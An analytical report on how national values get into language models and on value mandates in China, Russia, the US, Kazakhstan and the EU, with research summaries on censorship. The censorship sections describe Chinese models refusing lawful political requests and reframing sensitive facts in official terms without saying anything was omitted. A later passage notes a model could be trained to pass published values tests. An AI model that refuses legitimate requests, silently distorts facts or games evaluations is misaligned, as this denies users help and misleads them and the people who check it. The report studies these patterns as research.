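Trained values carry over to new topics, but more weakly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mixtures of two groups' majority opinions, such as those of American Democrats and Republicans. They varied each group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions not covered in training, the models moved towards the opinions that were more common in the mixture, but less than on the questions that were covered.

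Whether values carry over from one language to another depends on the method. VC-LLM scored low in English before the machine-written examples, which shows that a model that gives official answers in Chinese may not give them in English. By contrast, the steering directions that Xu and colleagues derived from Chinese text raised scores in all five other languages they tried.

Models tend to follow instructions about values less closely as a conversation gets longer. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) set the strength of a value, such as benevolence, at the first turn only and then asked 100 questions. The answers gradually drifted back towards neutral. In *Model vs. User* (2026), values set by instruction also drifted back towards the model's usual ones, more than values set by steering did. Training can reduce this drift. *CulSTAR* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to keep and update a memory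 of the cultural requirements in a conversation. This increased how often they met those requirements by up to 26.4 percentage points in conversations of up to 20 turns.

Later training can also remove the values. When Liu and colleagues gave slanted models a second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed opinions, the models became roughly balanced. Preference training on the same mixture left them nearly as slanted as before. Similarly, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that preference training on two popular general datasets barely changed the stances a model had learned from supervised fine-tuning. PLURAL's preference pairs probably had more effect because the answers in each pair were made to differ in values. A national developer who wants values to last would therefore do well to teach them through supervised fine-tuning, but anyone who can retrain the model can remove them the same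 way.

The models lost little general knowledge in these experiments. PLURAL's Brazilian model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 63.2% for the original. Steering lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by less than half a point on each of three groups of MMLU subjects. But an exam like this is weak evidence of whether a model's advice is still useful, and it would not detect VC-LLM's tendency to give only one side of a dispute.

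### How a 55–45 split becomes one answer

Suppose 55% of a country's adults think grown children should live near their parents, and 45% disagree. A developer collects 10,000 judgments on this question, and raters prefer the answer "yes" in 5,500 of them, so the training data represent the minority in exact proportion.

PLURAL uses a method called direct preference optimisation. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, the odds of "yes" become

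new odds = old odds × (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β),

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With PLURAL's setting of β = 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the odds grow 7.4 times. A model that began at 50–50 now answers "yes" with a probability of 88%. If the assistant always gives its most probable answer, as the models did in PLURAL's automated tests, it says "yes" in 100 conversations out of 100. A 60–40 split would reach 98% even before that last step.

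If 55% of a country's judgments on a question are "yes", supervised fine-tuning on them would train the model toward a 55% probability of answering "yes", but "yes" would still be the most probable answer every time. Some developers remove the minority's answers before training by recording only the majority's answer as the country's view.

Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but the experiments show the same tendency. Liu and colleagues found that all five sequences of training methods exaggerated the imbalance in the data on questions covered in training. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so a uniform answer is not inevitable. Even then, the models favoured whichever group supplied more of the examples.

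### Whose values are the target?

Each of these projects needed a definition of a nation's values. C-VARC took its framework from the Chinese state, while PLURAL relied on survey respondents. If a respondent thought bribery justifiable, or thought men had more right to jobs than women, PLURAL's method produced answers defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not impose their own values on the data, and they leave others to decide how to handle controversial values. The trained models barely moved towards their countries' scores on gender equality, possibly because Llama's earlier safety training limited the change.

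Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of target directly in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, using their Re3Culture dataset of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on the same measure). A sample of young city dwellers could therefore misrepresent a country almost as badly as a sample of foreigners. Language models playing members of a culture were a poor substitute for people because their responses varied too little and resembled those of adults under 45 more than those of older adults.

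The values people put first also depend on the situation. Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions of law and justice, but much less in decisions about their own lives. This is a problem for PLURAL, which infers people's advice in specific situations from their general survey answers. PLURAL's results on the GLOBE dilemmas suggest that national averages may still be informative where individual predictions fail.

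Ordinary user feedback is also a poor guide to values. Yao and colleagues looked at the explanations people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A company that trained a model on these choices could believe it was teaching the model a nation's morals when it was mostly teaching it which answers people found useful.

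The wording of the question also affects which values become the target. Yao and colleagues asked participants for their own values and for those they thought their community held, and the answers differed. PLURAL's evaluators judged what was typical of their country, so their judgments may favor familiar stereotypes. One evaluator in Japan described a society that prizes harmony and unity, but said they personally cared more about individual expression.

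## How does China make models follow official values, and what changes in their answers?

Developers can voluntarily train a country's values into a model, but in China they have less choice because the law requires public AI services to uphold an official set of values. This is a value mandate, meaning a law, standard or purchasing rule about which values a model's answers must respect or avoid. The Chinese mandate consists mainly of prohibitions, and the political ones have the most visible effects. Chinese models refuse requests about Chinese politics more often than American models do, and some newer ones answer in the government's terms instead of refusing. The law is probably one cause, but training data and companies' own caution also contribute, and no study has separated their effects.

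### From "core socialist values" to a filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the core socialist values, the same twelve words that C-VARC turned into rules of thumb. The content it forbids includes inciting people to overturn the socialist system, promoting separatism, "harming the nation's image", terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and fake and harmful information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate. An accurate answer about a famine or a massacre may well harm the nation's image, and the Measures don't specify which requirement takes priority.

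The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the matter. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and what instructions the people labelling it followed.

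Penalties come mostly from older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, regulators can issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend a service. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2023 that an earlier draft had included fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The draft also required providers to achieve results, while the final text requires them to take effective measures.

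Filing is now routine. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services that had filed by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Local regulators had also registered 435 applications that run on already filed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services for January and February 2026, and its next notice adds 72 for March and April.

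### What the national standard tests

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also called GB/T 45654-2025, gives engineers numerical tests for whether a model complies with Article 4, which has no such tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, but the text states that it supports filing and registration. State bodies and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek drafted it from a technical document of February 2024. Its American translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

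The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

The eight core-values risks closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. None of them concerns filial duty, divorce or the individual's place in the family, and the standard doesn't test whether a model is patriotic or friendly. A Chinese model can therefore pass while keeping the largely American outlook on private morality that Haslett and colleagues found.

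| Task for the provider | Minimum size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sample each data source, before and after collecting from it | Not fixed | Exclude the source if over 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy |
| Check the filtered training data | 4,000 items by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand; 98% by software |
| Keep a list of keywords | 10,000 | At least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination; weekly updates |
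| Test the model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions, with 1,000 drawn for each check | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Test questions that the model must refuse | A bank of 500, with 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Test questions that the model must answer | A bank of 500, with 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |

The 5% rule can exclude much more than the offending pages, because a "source" may be an entire web domain. If a newspaper's site counts as one source and 6% of its articles break the rules, the developer loses the whole site, including the sport and weather pages. Developers who use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard does not fix a ratio.

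The 90% mark is lenient because it applies to all the risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each core-values risk, or 400 in total. A model could fail half of those 400, answer everything else acceptably and still reach 90%. The refusal tests leave less room for such failures.

### Why there are two banks of refusal questions

The standard has one bank of questions that a model must refuse and a second that it should mostly answer, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. Without the second bank, developers would have good reason to make their models refuse any question about Chinese politics. This bank must include at least 20 questions on each of several subjects, among them China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. In a test of 300 questions from each bank, a model must refuse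 at least 285 from the first and may refuse no more than 15 from the second.

Under the standard's general rule, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. Its answers must also avoid the 31 risks. If the second bank included the question "Why does China have only one ruling party?" (an invented example), refusing it would count against the model, but an answer about how the Party suppresses its rivals could count as harming the national image. The safest course is to answer in the terms officials use, which is known as reframing. The standard does not require reframing, but these two rules together give developers a strong incentive to train models to do it.

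Users may not notice when the rules have shaped an answer. The standard's transparency clauses require a service to publish its general limitations, but not to tell users which answers the rules affected.

### What later rules add

Since 2023 China has extended its AI rules to new kinds of product. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, trace the rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to services that imitate human interaction in 2026, and judge that the system has largely taken shape. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that the rules on human-like services came into force in July 2026. That month the regulator also announced that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign. Seven services that run on phones completed their filings. The national standard already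 covers such services and requires them to check answers on the device, for example against a list of keywords.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law specifically on AI. The country's planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up work on a general AI law, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported, and made a similar announcement on 3 November. These announcements do not yet change which answers a model may give.

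### Refusals and wrong answers

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

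Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range, though Baichuan may have avoided errors partly by refusing so often.

Some of the inaccurate answers left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Another called Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, "a Japanese scientist". That may be an ordinary error, since a model trained on little text about Liu could invent a biography, but censorship may be the reason it had so little text about him.

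Pan and Xu looked for explanations other than regulation. The Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese-language text isn't the main cause. The gap between Chinese and American models mostly closed on the 30 less sensitive questions, where it should have persisted if the Chinese models were just weaker or served a market with different tastes.

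The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused least often of the four Chinese models. This fits the idea that the law increased refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the result. Some summaries leave ChatGLM out, including one by the think tank CEIAS that gives the range of refusal rates for Chinese models as 30% to 60%.

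### The same request about China and about Canada

Pan and Xu chose subjects that Chinese censors care about, so their study cannot show how Chinese models treat the same request about another country. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, comparing four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) with four American ones (two GPT models, Claude and Gemini).

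Their first test used 58 requests for help with political harms, such as rigging an election, and 58 requests for non-political harms of similar severity, such as hacking. They calculated

D = (C₁ − U₁) − (C₂ − U₂),

where C and U are the refusal rates of the Chinese and American models, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for political and non-political requests. A positive D means that the Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests, over and above any general difference in caution.

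D was 18.4 percentage points, but this could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them give a result at least as large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, D falls to −0.9. This does not contradict Pan and Xu, who asked for information rather than for help with something like rigging an election, which every developer has reasons to block.

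The second test gave much clearer results. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in English, as if from ordinary citizens, about peaceful, lawful political activity, and changed only the cities and the name of the government.

| Setting of the request | Refusals, Chinese models | Refusals, American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

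Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. A general reluctance to discuss politics cannot explain this difference. The result may help explain why the Oversight Board found that nationality poorly predicted refusals, since the Board averaged the results for China with those for four other restrictive places.

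The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed a view. They even refused requests to organise people in support of the government more often (53.7%) than requests to write criticism without organising anyone (41.7%). An assistant designed only to promote the government would presumably help the government's supporters organise. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left up a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

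Refusing solitary criticism still goes further than this logic requires, and the models can distinguish it from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled 95.2% of the solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation.

The Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. The difference in outright refusals between Chinese and foreign settings was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English, and deflection explains only part of that. An audit that counts only refusals will therefore miss some of the help that models withhold from Chinese speakers.

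### From refusing to reframing

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured reframing directly in models that can read images. They showed seven Chinese and two Western models 200 pictures connected with sensitive Chinese subjects. In some trials they altered the picture or replaced it with the subject's name. Claude then judged whether each of the 21,708 answers advanced the government's account, using a list of facts that a faithful answer should contain.

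One model described tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. Neither answer contains an apology or any other sign that something was left out.

Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Release | Refusals | Answers with official framing |
|---|---|---|---|
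| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

We would expect this pattern if developers were responding to the standard's two demands, to answer questions about China and to avoid harming its image. But we can't confirm this from the dates, because all four models came out after both the Interim Measures and the technical document on which the drafters based the standard, so there is no earlier Qwen model to compare them with.

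Better capabilities may also account for part of the rise. A model has to recognise a dissident's face before it can reframe who the person is, and newer models probably recognise more faces. The typical answer also grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which leaves more room for an official phrase. The models differ in size, and the last has a new architecture. Four generations are too few to show a statistically significant trend.

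The percentages are probably too low. Three human experts also judged 200 of the answers, and Claude missed more than half of those that a majority of the experts flagged, while seldom flagging any others. The experts often disagreed about framing but agreed almost completely about refusals.

Averaged over all trials, Chinese models used official framing in 12.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for the two Western models. The size of this gap depends on the judge. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the Chinese rate was only 1.6 times the Western one, and with so few models the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest on the most sensitive pictures (18.4% vs. 5.9%) and small on officially acceptable ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao (3.5% vs. 0.4%).

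### How much of this comes from the law?

The most direct evidence is the regulator's report, quoted by Pan and Xu, on a 2025 enforcement campaign. The regulator says the campaign led Baichuan to stop using questionable data sources and the company 360 to improve its blocking of politically sensitive content. But these are changes to data and filters, and the report does not show how much the models' answers changed.

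Training data can produce official framing without any legal pressure on the developer. Yang and colleagues found that asking questions in Chinese instead of English raised the rate of official framing from 7.1% to 18.7% in Chinese models and from 1.6% to 6.4% in Western models. Western models questioned in Chinese were thus nearly as likely to use official framing as Chinese models questioned in English. The Interim Measures are unlikely to have shaped the Western models, so Chinese-language training text is a more plausible cause of their increase.

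Other research supports this explanation. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) found signs of censorship in every model they evaluated, including Western ones. A study in *Nature* examined Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. *Fortune* (2026) reported on the study and noted that the evidence did not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies' models. The Chinese state still influences models through decades of censorship and state media, and a different AI law would not remove that influence.

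The effect of company caution is harder to separate from that of the law. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 22.9% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere, although Chinese law gives an American company little reason to refuse them. The models may have learned to treat China as a sensitive subject, or to avoid helping with activities that could endanger a user there, such as organising a petition. Setting a request in China raised the refusal rate by 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones. The 39-point gap between these increases is a rough measure of what is specific to the Chinese models, but it still combines the effects of law, training data and company policy.

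Vague laws also make companies cautious. A company that cannot tell exactly what harms the nation's image may block too much, because blocking too little risks a suspension. This might explain why DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall near rock inscriptions praising Mao. The law does not forbid such advice, and DeepSeek might have answered if the law were narrower. The standard's second refusal bank now discourages such unnecessary refusals.

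The effects also reach places where the law does not apply. The Measures cover only services for the mainland public, though Pan and Xu describe them as requiring government approval for every Chinese model before release. Yang and colleagues found official framing in models that anyone can download and run without a Chinese company's online filters, so the framing comes from the models themselves. A developer outside China who builds an assistant on one of these models may unknowingly pass that framing on to users.

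## What do Russia, the United States and other governments require?

Russia and the United States both have rules about the values in a model's answers, but these rules bind far fewer developers than China's do. Russia's rules apply to developers who want official status and support from the state, and the American rules apply to those who want a federal contract. Laws in Kazakhstan and the European Union cover many more AI systems, but they don't list national values that a model's answers must respect.

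### Russia's "sovereign" and "national" models

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first law on AI, No. 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (sl.legal, 2026) describes it as a framework that leaves most of the detail to later government rules. The law covers only large foundation models, which it defines as programs with at least 1 billion parameters that can do many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat as Russian examples, and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as foreign ones.

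The law creates two kinds of official status, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out three conditions that apply to both:

- Russian public bodies, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, must control more than half of the votes in the company that develops the model.
- The company must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia.
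- The model must pass a check that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The developer of a sovereign model must also carry out every stage of the work itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model can include foreign components if they have an open-source licence. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these components can be entire models, such as Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek. A national Russian assistant could therefore inherit the official Chinese framing that Yang and colleagues found in Qwen, and a check for Russian values might not test for it.

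The main benefit of either status is state support, which may include money, property, loan guarantees and information. Developers of these models also don't need rights holders' permission to train them on copyrighted works that are freely available online. Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) notes that only sovereign and national models can receive state support, and that preserving traditional values is one of the law's stated reasons for offering it.

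The government may also reserve certain uses for these models. The law's explanatory note refers mainly to state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be longer. Foreign models remain legal for everything else. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko gave this reason for the scheme in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026): "It was important for us to give Russian AI its own color".

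The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on sovereign and national models, and the power to reserve uses, take effect on 1 March 2027. Systems already in place on that date may keep using another model until 1 September 2032, even for a reserved use, if they process and store their data in Russia. For example, a ministry that installs a system based on DeepSeek on Russian servers in February 2027 could run it for another five and a half years.

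### What Russia dropped from the March draft

The digital ministry's first draft, published in March 2026, was much stricter. It allowed the state to prohibit or restrict "cross-border" AI technologies. Osborn reported for Reuters that this could have meant a ban on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The draft also had a third category, "trusted" models, for government systems and critical infrastructure. To count as sovereign or national, a model had to be developed in Russia by Russian developers using Russian data.

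Businesses objected that these rules would make AI more expensive to use, delay new products, push development abroad and restrict Russians' access to advanced technology. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, they pointed out that no Russian model met all the criteria for sovereignty, because every Russian developer used foreign components and open datasets. Experts added that many Russian services run on open foreign models such as DeepSeek, so a ban would have shut down working products. A presidential council on civil law complained that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright.

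The government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13. It removed the ban, the trusted category, the requirement for Russian data, and the rules on liability and on copyright in works made with AI. After these changes, a source in the Russian IT industry judged that Sberbank's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

Companies had less success with the values clause. The law's general principles still include "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", although Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI, requiring ‘respect for traditional Russian values’* reports that this wording had also drawn questions. The clause may have survived because it placed little burden on companies while nobody knew what a model would have to do to comply. The stricter rules could also return in another law. Firm.One notes that work continues on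 other federal AI laws, including the March draft under its original title.

### Does Russia's values check exist yet?

At the start of December 2026 the check was still only a draft, part of a package of proposed rules that the digital ministry had published in late November. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the proposed steps. A laboratory first examines the model. If its report is favourable, the developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and sends them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission then makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a register that it plans to make public.

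The laboratory would be the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the federal budget would pay for its work. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that developers would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the laboratory unlimited API access to the model. The laboratory would put test questions to the model and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models trained as evaluators. The draft is due to take effect on 1 March 2027, the same day as the statuses.

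Business FM's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reported in August that the check would be voluntary. A company that sells an assistant only to private customers could ignore it. But if the government reserved many uses for approved models, a company might need to pass the check to stay in business. An expert told Business FM in November that the bureaucracy in the proposed rules could slow the development of Russian models.

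Under the draft, the laboratory would publish its test questions and update them no more than once a year, so a developer could train a model to give approved answers to those questions and change little else. Since trained values carry over less strongly to new topics, such a model might answer differently on other subjects. The evaluator models' own leanings could also affect the results.

The content of the questions matters even more. The obvious starting point is a presidential decree of November 2022 that lists Russia's traditional values, including patriotism, service to the Fatherland, the strong family, collectivism and "the priority of the spiritual over the material". The Russian check would resemble the Chinese one if the laboratory asked mainly about politics and history. Testing the whole list would also cover private morality, which China's standard leaves out, and a developer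 might then have to retrain a model's general outlook.

It is also unclear which of the five designs the law requires. A model could "comply" with traditional values by never attacking them, which is close to obeying local law, or it might have to argue for them. Putin's explanation fits the second reading better. He said that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly suggests those values to other people, and that Russia must control how its models behave to prevent this. A model that never discussed values would satisfy that concern only partly, because its advice on family or work would still reflect some set of values.

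### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) usually refers to programmes that aim to improve the position of women and minorities in an organisation.

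Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible" to the user. A model can still write the best case for affirmative action if a civil servant asks for it. Vendors can meet the second condition by disclosing, for instance, the system prompt, the model's specifications or its evaluations. The order is therefore partly a transparency rule. A developer that publishes the values it trains into its model, as OpenAI and Anthropic already largely do, is in a better position than one that keeps them secret.

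The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal purchasing, issued memo M-26-04 in December 2025 to implement the order. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model (often called a model card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask how the company trained the model and tested it for bias, and what controls it offers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

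This test is lighter than China's or the laboratory examination that Russia plans, because an American vendor mostly has to hand over documents. But if a vendor breaks the principles and does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

The order binds only companies that sell to the federal government, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It could affect other users indirectly, because a developer normally trains one model and sells it to everyone. If a company changed its post-training to satisfy the government, its consumer assistant's answers would change too. The company could instead write a separate system prompt for federal customers, which would be much cheaper and leave the consumer product unchanged.

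### Is a rule against "woke AI" neutral?

Some of the order's complaints have little to do with ideology. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Google's Gemini produced such pictures in early 2024, and Google apologised. Historians of any political opinion would call them inaccurate, so the truth-seeking principle would cover them without any mention of DEI.

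The definition of DEI is harder to defend because it includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. These are political terms, but researchers also study whether the things these terms describe exist, and to what extent. A model asked why some groups receive fewer job interviews would have to discuss at least some of these ideas to answer fully. If it avoided them to stay neutral, it could violate the truth-seeking principle.

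A defender of the order could reply that discussing a concept is different from building it into a model as an assumption. The words "such as" mean that DEI is only one example of a dogma. On this reading, a developer who trained a model to deny that systemic racism exists would break the rule as clearly as one who trained it to assume it does. The operative sentence about partisan judgments supports this reading, since it doesn't mention a side.

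But the order names no dogma from the political right, which is likely to affect how companies apply it. A vendor worried about a contract will look first for the faults its customer has complained about, so it has a strong reason to test whether its model is too favourable to diversity programmes and less reason to test whether it is too hostile to them. In Patten's terms, the sentence about partisan judgments treats rival views equally, but the order as a whole singles one out. An order with the same two principles and examples from both sides, or no examples, would have a much better claim to neutrality.

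### "American values" at home and abroad

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on the same day as the order. The plan calls for models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but also for leading open models "founded on American values". It proposes that the government evaluate Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. Another order signed that day promotes the export of American AI and the adoption of American standards and governance models abroad.

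Neutrality at home and American values abroad are compatible if those values are free speech and open debate, because an assistant that sets out both sides of an argument would then be both neutral and American. This is probably the most charitable way to read the plan, which discusses free speech and American values under a single heading. A government that considers some subjects, such as the monarchy or religion, unfit for debate would still object, because it would regard presenting both sides of them as taking a side.

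But the plan does not define American values, so the phrase could also come to mean the preferences of whichever administration is in office. The order's treatment of DEI shows how easily this can happen. A later president could keep the phrase "American values" and the purchasing rule, replace the examples, and push developers in the opposite direction. An assistant that followed each of these orders would fail the test of whether its answers stay the same after an election.

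### Kazakhstan and the European Union

Russia's neighbour Kazakhstan does not follow the Russian model in its law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law bases regulation on seven principles, including legality, equality, transparency, privacy and safety, and none of the seven mentions national traditions or spiritual values. It calls human beings, their lives, rights and freedoms "the highest value" in building and running AI systems, and requires that systems preserve people's autonomy and free will. It also prohibits systems that manipulate people subconsciously or exploit their vulnerabilities.

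Article 11 of Kazakhstan's AI law requires the results of AI systems to comply with the country's legislation, and Article 17 prohibits systems that create or distribute results that the law forbids. These clauses apply existing and future speech laws to AI. If parliament banned some kind of speech, assistants would have to avoid it too, even if the AI law were not amended. Kazakhstan thus requires the second of the five designs, obeying local law, and leaves the values to the rest of its legal system. Article 7 gives users a right to information about a system's limitations in general, but it does not clearly require an assistant to say that the law has shortened a particular answer.

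The European Union's AI Act also refers to values. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, but mainly by regulating what people do with AI. It bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It also bans most forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks to society.

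The Act's rights requirements are closer to a value floor, a minimum that applies whatever else an assistant's developer believes, than to a national identity. The Act does not prescribe a model's opinions on the European Union, marriage or the monarchy, or require them to be European, so an assistant could argue for leaving the EU without breaking it. Developers who want their model to reflect European values, as the makers of Teuken did, go further than the law requires. The Act is not neutral between all views, however, because it upholds fundamental rights that some people reject.

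### The requirements compared

| Place | Who is bound | What the rules require | How the authorities or developers test it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of AI services to the mainland public | Uphold core socialist values and avoid prohibited content | Providers run tests set out in a national standard; many must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Correction of the model, warnings, suspension of the service, or penalties under older laws |
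| Russia | Developers who seek sovereign or national status | Comply with Russian law and traditional values | Under the draft rules, a state-funded laboratory compares answers with reference data | No status, and so no special state support or access to reserved uses; the state has not yet set specific penalties |
| United States | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Vendors supply documents and a way to report bad answers; agencies can ask for more | The agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system |
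| Kazakhstan | Owners and operators of AI systems | Produce only results that comply with national law; respect equality and human autonomy | Owners manage their own risks; the law sets no test of values | Liability under other laws; owners must suspend or end prohibited uses |
| European Union | Developers and professional users of AI, with duties that depend on the risk | Respect fundamental rights and avoid prohibited practices; no required opinions | Risk assessments and documentation; no test of a model's opinions | Fines and restrictions on access to the market |

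## Do sovereign AI projects give their models national values?

Few sovereign AI projects deliberately give their models national values. Most governments back these projects to secure a supply of AI, build a domestic industry or improve support for local languages. Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest exception, and the Swiss values its makers chose are largely rules for staying neutral. Many national developers start from an American or Chinese model, so theirs can end up with values that nobody in the country chose.

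### Why governments want their own AI

Sovereign AI is AI that a country builds or controls itself, at any level from computing power to the model. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that governments want it for different reasons. European governments mainly want to keep personal data at home. Governments in the Middle East and much of Asia are betting that a domestic AI sector will benefit their economies. Governments of smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off.

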